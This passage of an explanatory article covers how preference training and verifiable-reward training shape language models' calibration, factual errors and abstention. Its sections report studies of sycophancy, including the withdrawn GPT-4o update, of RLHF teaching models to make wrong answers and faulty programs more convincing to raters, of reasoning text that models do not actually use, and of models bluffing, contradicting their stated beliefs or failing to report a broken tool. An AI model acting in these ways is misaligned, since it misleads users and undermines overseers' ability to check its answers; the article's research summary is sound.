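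The raters' inability to spot errors doesn't fully explain the increase, because these rates also come from contractors' labels. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when the two conflicted during training, and it reversed that priority for the final evaluation. During training, they may have recognised some made-up claims and still preferred the answers that contained them.

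OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reports that post-training improved factuality. Such gains fit the formula. A misconception can be the most probable answer in web text, but a rater who knows better, or looks it up, will prefer the correction. Preference training can then lead the model to give the correction where next-token training alone would have it repeat the misconception.

### Confidence before and after preference training

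The GPT-4 report plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after post-training. Accuracy on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so post-training made the model's probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy without making it noticeably worse at choosing answers.

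Next-token loss penalises miscalibration, but the reward does not. Suppose that, on a group of questions with two possible answers, the starting model gives its top answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher whether or not it is right, perhaps because it sounds familiar, training with a penalty weight of 0.5 raises its probability to 92%. Its accuracy stays at 60%, so the model becomes overconfident. If the reward model instead scored the correct answer 1 point higher every time, the trained model's top answer would always be right but would have an average probability of 88%, so the model would be underconfident.

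Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 650 experiments with open-ended questions. They measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed in meaning. Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

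Released models differ in many ways, so a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B is more informative. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and a version fine-tuned on example answers kept most of that calibration. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. The damage in this case therefore came from preference training, not from post-training in general.

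Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3 4B on the same data in different ways. Fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points, whereas DPO and another reinforcement-learning method made confidence less reliable. Qwen3 had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment also shows that later fine-tuning can reverse some of the loss in reliability. However, the fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement may not carry over to other questions.

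*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger improvement in calibration on one task. Adjusting a DPO model's temperature reduced its calibration gap from 19.5 points to 11.3, and fine-tuning with an added calibration term reduced the gap to 2.4. When the researchers trained on the calibration term alone, the gap was close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, which is no better than random guessing. Developers therefore can't substitute calibration for a signal about which answers are right.

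### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The assistants were less likely to give the right answer if the user had suggested a wrong one, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers also analysed human comparisons of the kind used to train reward models, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

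Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so preference training isn't its only cause. Accurate text prediction also favors agreement, since a false statement in the prompt makes further false statements more likely. Preference training could correct this tendency, but not if the raters reward it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

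Users are poor judges of whether an assistant should have corrected them, because they don't know which of their beliefs are mistaken. A paid rater reading the same conversation may not share the mistaken belief and may have time to check it. The GPT-4o case is good evidence that rewarding a model for user approval can make it too agreeable, but OpenAI didn't publish a measurement of how many more false answers the updated model gave.

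### Persuading raters of wrong answers

Preference training might also teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge the answer with the story in front of them. For the programs, raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. RLHF raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs.

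| Task and reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs from before training, so they had not become careless.

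Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model's input didn't include the story, so it could judge only how an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct. The language model received so little of each story that about 86–88% of the training examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

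Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

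Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that real raters don't have time to check long documents, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates this. But the raters in their own study could still check part of a story in three minutes, whereas their reward model had no access to it.

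The story experiment is therefore good evidence about an extreme case, in which the reward carries almost no information about correctness, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In the extreme case, training makes wrong answers more persuasive, including to real people. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models gave better answers and misled raters far less often.

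### Giving raters evidence

If raters approve wrong answers because they can't check them, better tools should help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and their majority vote was correct on 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was correct on 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote.

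Leaving only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, which implies that they judged about 85% of the hard sentences correctly. When they were also shown the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. The benefit of seeing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then help that steered them more strongly toward an answer was making them less accurate.

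*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question about a film director that one of three unassisted raters answered correctly. Three other raters received a list of smaller questions that an AI model had already answered. Each relied on a different one of those answers and named a different wrong director. The researchers picked this example because the assistance had an unusually large effect, so it doesn't show how often assistance misleads raters.

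Developers can also put fact-checking into the reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker supported led models to write less detailed or less relevant answers. Training that also rewarded detail and relevance reduced the rate of unsupported claims by an average of 23 percentage points across six benchmarks and made answers more detailed. The fact-checking reward still depends on which sources the fact-checker finds and how well it reads them. For mathematics and code, a program can often test the answer directly.

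## Training on answers that can be checked automatically

Raters can prefer a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers instead train a model on the results of automatic checks, such as running code or comparing a number with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular and that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

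### From a verdict to an update

The best-known algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older method that needs more memory. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often eight. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then turns each reward into a weight by comparing it with the rest of the group:

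$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, Aᵢ is that answer's weight, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and answers with negative weights less probable, in proportion to the weight.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, its weight is +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If none or all of the answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no right answer in 92% of groups of eight, so this training depends on the base model's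 coverage of correct answers.

Next-token training also works by making answers more probable. In RLVR, though, the model writes the answers itself, and the reward determines how much each one counts. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward,

$$J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer. The source distribution does not appear in the formula. If 40% of texts name Canberra as Australia's capital, the model with the lowest next-token loss gives Canberra a probability of 40%, but the model with the highest reward gives it 100%, provided the answer key is right. Similarly, a working program earns the full reward even if no programmer would have written it that way.

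Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The closed-form solution for preference training then also applies here, with the checker's result as the reward.

### Learning from rare worked solutions

Text can be hard to learn from even when all its answers are correct. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a task called parity. The model sees 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Some training examples state only the product, while others write out the running products first. For example, with only four numbers, +1, −1, −1, −1, the short answer is −1 and the long answer is +1, −1, +1, −1.

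The running products are easy to learn because each step multiplies two numbers. The short answer is very hard to learn because a model gets no benefit from a partial solution. A model that knows 49 of the 50 numbers still has only an even chance of guessing the product.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on text in which 25% of examples had the working. After 50,000 training steps, with 256 new examples in each, the models had learned to do the working and wrote it out 25% of the time. Otherwise they guessed. Their sampled answers were therefore right 62.5% of the time:

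$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5=0.625$$

They were right only about 50% of the time under greedy decoding, no better than chance. A perfect predictor of this text would always have been right, so they failed because training did not find such a predictor, as in the star-graph task.

Greedy decoding fails because of the first two tokens. A long answer always starts by repeating the first number of the input, and a short answer starts with the product, which matches that number half the time. The model therefore gives the first number a probability of 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, and greedy decoding picks it. Long answers account for 0.25 of that 0.625, so the model then gives a 40% probability to continuing with the next running product and 60% to stopping. Greedy decoding stops, and the output is only the first number of the input.

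If p is the share of examples with working, the probability of continuing is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This exceeds one half when p is above one third. In the experiments, greedy decoding also began to succeed at about the same value of p. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the same threshold holds for a simpler, linear model.

Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers. In its simplest form, the model samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. This keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 25/(25 + 37.5) = 40%. That is above one third, so with greedy decoding the model now writes out the working and gets the right product. Two more rounds raise the share to 57% and then 73%. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so even if only 1% of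 the examples had working, six rounds would bring the share above one third.

In the experiments, a short phase of reinforcement learning brought greedy decoding to 100% accuracy, and answers grew from 1 token to 50. The rewards did not depend on length. Long answers became more common because they were more often right. This may also help explain why reasoning models write more as training continues. Three algorithms worked, although the simplest was unstable when it sampled at a high temperature and checked only the final number.

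Reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early, even though the answers still grew longer. The models also needed training examples that showed the working. In a similar experiment on multiplying five-digit numbers, with working in 25% of examples, greedy accuracy rose from near zero to 100%. With seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of examples, the models never learned the long method during next-token training in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no use of that method to reinforce.

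The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions, and then beyond it. By then, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, so the researchers suspect it was drawing on its original training text.

### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

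In the parity experiment, the model already used one method a quarter of the time, and reinforcement learning made that method common. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can do more than make a model's existing methods more common.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics. They made similar comparisons on programming and problems with images, using starting models that already had some fine-tuning. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

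A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Right on problem A | Right on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Two thirds of the base model's groups of eight answers to problem B would contain no correct answer, so they would provide no training signal for GRPO. Meanwhile, updates on problem A could change parameters the model needs for problem B.

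Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of current models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are limited by those of their base models. In a test on only two problems, they also found that a base model gave high probability to an RLVR model's solutions. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model however many attempts each had.

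One objection is that some of the base model's successes are luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the RLVR version of Qwen2.5-32B outscored its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, and its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks.

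A small AI model judged the reasoning in these tests, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. Yue and colleagues had also checked for luck by reading the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. They found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the problems. They also found that base models overtook the trained models in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck probably explains some of the base models' success on AIME, but not their programming results.

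Another possibility is that most experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained for much longer. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns but also a loss in pass@k. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains from prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Higher accuracy alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the base model might have found the same answers with more attempts.

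*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RLVR, even though standard training tends to lower pass@256 overall. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that pass@256 can fall overall even as a model improves on hard problems. The base model may still have had a small chance of solving the problems it failed, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

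### A few decisions that matter

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where an RLVR model behaves differently from its base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the RLVR model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, which happened at about 4% of token positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 77% to 109%.

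The RLVR model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. Later choices contributed more, since accuracy reached only 14.7% when the researchers kept this opening but used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either.

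Changing 4% of the tokens can redirect an entire answer because the base model continues from each changed token. Answers with tokens taken from the RLVR model averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RLVR model's own 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The experiment supports the view that the base model can carry out most of the steps in a solution, but it also shows that the model often fails to choose the right steps.

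The mixed procedure also kept more of the base model's variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model. It isn't a practical replacement for RLVR because it requires the RLVR model and runs both models for every token.

These results also limit an earlier claim that a base model can match reinforcement learning if sampling favours whole answers with high probability. Zhang and colleagues found that this method raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on the easier MATH-500 benchmark but gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling on AIME.

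### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning at different stages

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before RLVR. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order is necessary. They trained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, including many mathematical texts, and applied different kinds of further training to checkpoints saved during that run.

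Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. Starting from a checkpoint trained on 4 billion tokens, it raised the share of school mathematics problems solved in one attempt from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% covers only successful runs, and some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve.

How reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning depended on how many solutions per problem were used for fine-tuning. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt than fine-tuning on one solution per problem, and matched fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It used only the dataset's final answers, not its worked solutions. When the researchers fine-tuned on all the solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone did best with 8 or 32 attempts, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did best with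 a single attempt. A varied set of solutions can teach a model approaches it would rarely find by sampling its own solutions.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model was less effective than fine-tuning. A model four times as large started from higher accuracy but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain considerably. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning extended a skill to new contexts only if the pretraining text had included at least a few examples of those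 contexts.

Bansal and colleagues also suggest that the dispute over new abilities arises because fine-tuning narrows the model's range of answers. In their experiments, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved pass@1 but lowered pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved both. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still overtook the trained ones. Yue and colleagues allowed many more attempts, so the results may differ partly because the two studies compared models at different numbers of attempts.

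### Right answers with poor reasoning

Most checkers judge only the final answer, but there is reason to expect RLVR to improve the reasoning too. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions have sound reasoning, and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the others. The average reward is 0.42. In a large group, GRPO gives sound solutions an average weight of +0.97 and unsound ones −0.24. Wen and colleagues prove that sound reasoning gets a positive average weight whenever it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

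The proof is about averages, however, and a flawed method that happens to give the right answer every time earns as much reward as a sound one. In the paper's training run, nearly all sampled answers to the easier training questions were eventually right, but a substantial share still had faulty reasoning.

A model may also write reasoning that it doesn't use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested how much an answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how the probability of the answer changed. They also removed the answer from the reasoning, gave the rest to another model, and checked whether that model's answer stayed the same when it couldn't see the question.

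During training, the reasoning became less important to the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks, and less sufficient on its own in 17. In matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where the reasoning ended with low scores on both measures, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

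The answers on those tasks still became more accurate, so the problem mainly affects people who want to check an answer by reading the reasoning. Fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions before RLVR improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without reducing accuracy.

### Gains from rewards with no information

A rise in accuracy after RLVR doesn't prove that rewarding correct answers caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only responses that matched an incorrect answer key raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

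After training with random or wrong rewards, the model wrote computer code as part of its reasoning in about 90% or more of its answers, up from 65%, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%. That increase is a little over half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved.

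Random weights should cancel out on average, but GRPO also limits how far an update can push a token's probability, which is called clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This helps if those behaviors lead to correct answers. Random and wrong rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

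Memorised test questions may also have contributed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculations and found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that memorisation fully explains the gains, because the evidence for memorisation covers only test sets such as MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training cutoff. Any study that attributes a gain to a checker should include a run with random rewards and test more than one family of models.

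### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, for example when an answer is in an unexpected format. AI models that act as judges and tests for computer programs more often accept wrong answers.

If errors are random, they mainly slow training down. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a model should keep learning as long as this gap,

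$$J=1-(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})-(\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

is above zero (this J is not the expected reward). Below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones, and training makes the model worse. In programming experiments by *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score during training stayed between 0.85 and 0.91 as long as neither error rate exceeded 40%, although the researchers did nearly every run only once. The theory is less reliable for some models. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though the gap was still 0.4.

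A checker that accepts wrong answers does more harm when those answers share a pattern that the model can learn to produce. The model's reward then keeps rising while its accuracy stalls or collapses, as with a faulty reward model in preference training. This can happen even if the checker rarely makes the mistake at first, because training makes rewarded answers more common. A low error rate on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that a checker will remain reliable during training.

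### Questions that no program can check

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. No program can reliably determine whether a historical explanation is fair or whether medical advice suits a particular patient. Developers can have an AI model grade such answers against a list of criteria, but both the criteria and the grades may be wrong.

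Training on checkable tasks could still help with other questions if the reasoning carried over. But *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training task and then use an unreliable one on problems that are harder and of a different kind.

Factual questions often have an answer key, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model has never seen. If the model guesses a birthday at random, a group of eight answers will contain the right date only about 2% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing. When a guess is right, the update makes that date more likely, but it may also make the model more likely to guess in general, because a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else gives no credit for "I don't know".

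## Error rates of released models and the choice to answer or abstain

Testers ask current models factual questions without web access to find out what the models do when they lack a fact. They sort the responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Tests combine the three counts differently, so a model can rank first on one measure and far lower on another.

### How the tests score answers

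SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind's 2025 clean-up of an older OpenAI benchmark, has 1,000 short questions with one answer each. Its main score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. With C correct and W wrong answers to N questions, this simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2C}{N+C+W}$$

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a larger test, *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts an abstention as zero. A separate hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

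The table applies these measures to three invented models.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77 | 60 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| Declined | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 21% | 14% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 91% | 25% | 25% |
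| Correct minus incorrect | 56 | 50 | 0 |
| SimpleQA Verified score | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

People use "hallucination rate" for any of the three percentages. Models B and C have the same rate under the last one, the AA-Omniscience definition, even though half of C's answers are wrong, compared with only one in seven of B's. That definition is useful for learning what a model does when it lacks a fact, but not for deciding how far to trust an answer.

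"Hallucination" also has other meanings. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain any factual error, so it tends to rise with response length. If a response makes 20 independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, it has an 18% chance of containing an error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also covers "input hallucination", which means misreporting the contents of a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

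### What the developers report

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted users. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, where its net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones) was 0.57. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 100%, it answered at most 21.5% of the questions incorrectly. It appears to have declined only about 2% of the questions, which would mean it answered about 77.5% correctly and 20.5% incorrectly, close to Model A's results.

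The new model's net score was slightly below that of Mythos 5, the previous version, but within the margin of error. Anthropic reports that the new model abstains less often and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. If both versions had the same factual knowledge, the extra correct and incorrect answers nearly cancelled out, so the new model was right on only about half of the questions that the old one would have declined. This is a rough estimate because the new model's factual knowledge may also have changed.

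The ranking of Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, depends heavily on the measure used. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it came first on AA-Omniscience's main index and on factual recall but 15th on the non-hallucination rate. It answered more questions correctly than any other model tested, but on the remaining questions it was more likely than many of them to give a wrong answer rather than abstain. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released in July 2026, is more prone to hallucinate than Fable 5 and recalls facts less well, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* from the same publisher. On Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.1 had a higher net score than every other Claude model except Mythos 5.

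Anthropic tested an earlier model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview, on a different test, its internal set of difficult questions written by people. The model answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card published in April 2026.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checked whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models had little time to reason. It warns that the error rates in this test should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen because they were difficult.

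These measures count errors without separating correct answers from abstentions, so a model could improve by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them. The choice of questions may also favour the newer model. If many of the flagged errors came from Sol, the test contains many questions Sol got wrong, and an equally accurate model that made different mistakes would appear to make fewer errors.

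In another test, which is closer to measuring abstention, OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool didn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. This is good evidence that Astra more often admits it couldn't look something up, but admitting a tool is broken is easier than recognising a gap in one's own memory.

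Some false answers are not caused by missing knowledge. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models did under pressure from a user or a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation). When instructed to, it sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, although its reasoning treated the claim as false and the request as harmless. However, it misreported its inputs less often than earlier models and was less sycophantic.

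### Why models still guess after post-training

A base model makes errors because it lacks facts, but developers could in principle train it afterwards to decline when it doesn't know the answer. *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the usual benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. The paper compares models to students who bluff on an exam because it doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

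The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower under its criteria than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. On several of the others, language models grade the answers and may mark a confident bluff as correct. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough to reduce hallucinations, because a model that declines when unsure will still score lower on all the other benchmarks than one that guesses.

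When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model with "I don't know" answers, its correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and its wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The model would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, its score per 100 questions would rise from −14 to +14.

The incentive is real, but the paper doesn't measure experimentally how much of the guessing in released models the incentive causes. Models can also learn to guess from expert answers written without regard to what the model knows, and from raters who like confident answers. Some of the scoring has changed since the paper appeared. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines several benchmarks. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and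 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

*Why language models hallucinate* proposes telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it has to be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

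$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The first version of the paper prints 2 here, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A model that is 30% confident should expect

$$0.3-0.7\times3=-1.8$$

points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% confident should expect 0.6 points and should answer. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

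Some school and university entrance exams have used penalties of this kind, as have earlier hallucination tests. The paper's proposal differs in stating the threshold t openly and adding it to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as the programming test SWE-bench. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on a number the models were not given, with higher penalties favoring more cautious models. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds t.

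Existing scores also imply a confidence threshold. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, so it rewards any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. About half of the extra answers from Mythos 5.1 were right, so its net score hardly changed. For someone who needs 75% confidence, the penalty would be three points, and the same answers would lose an average of about one point each.

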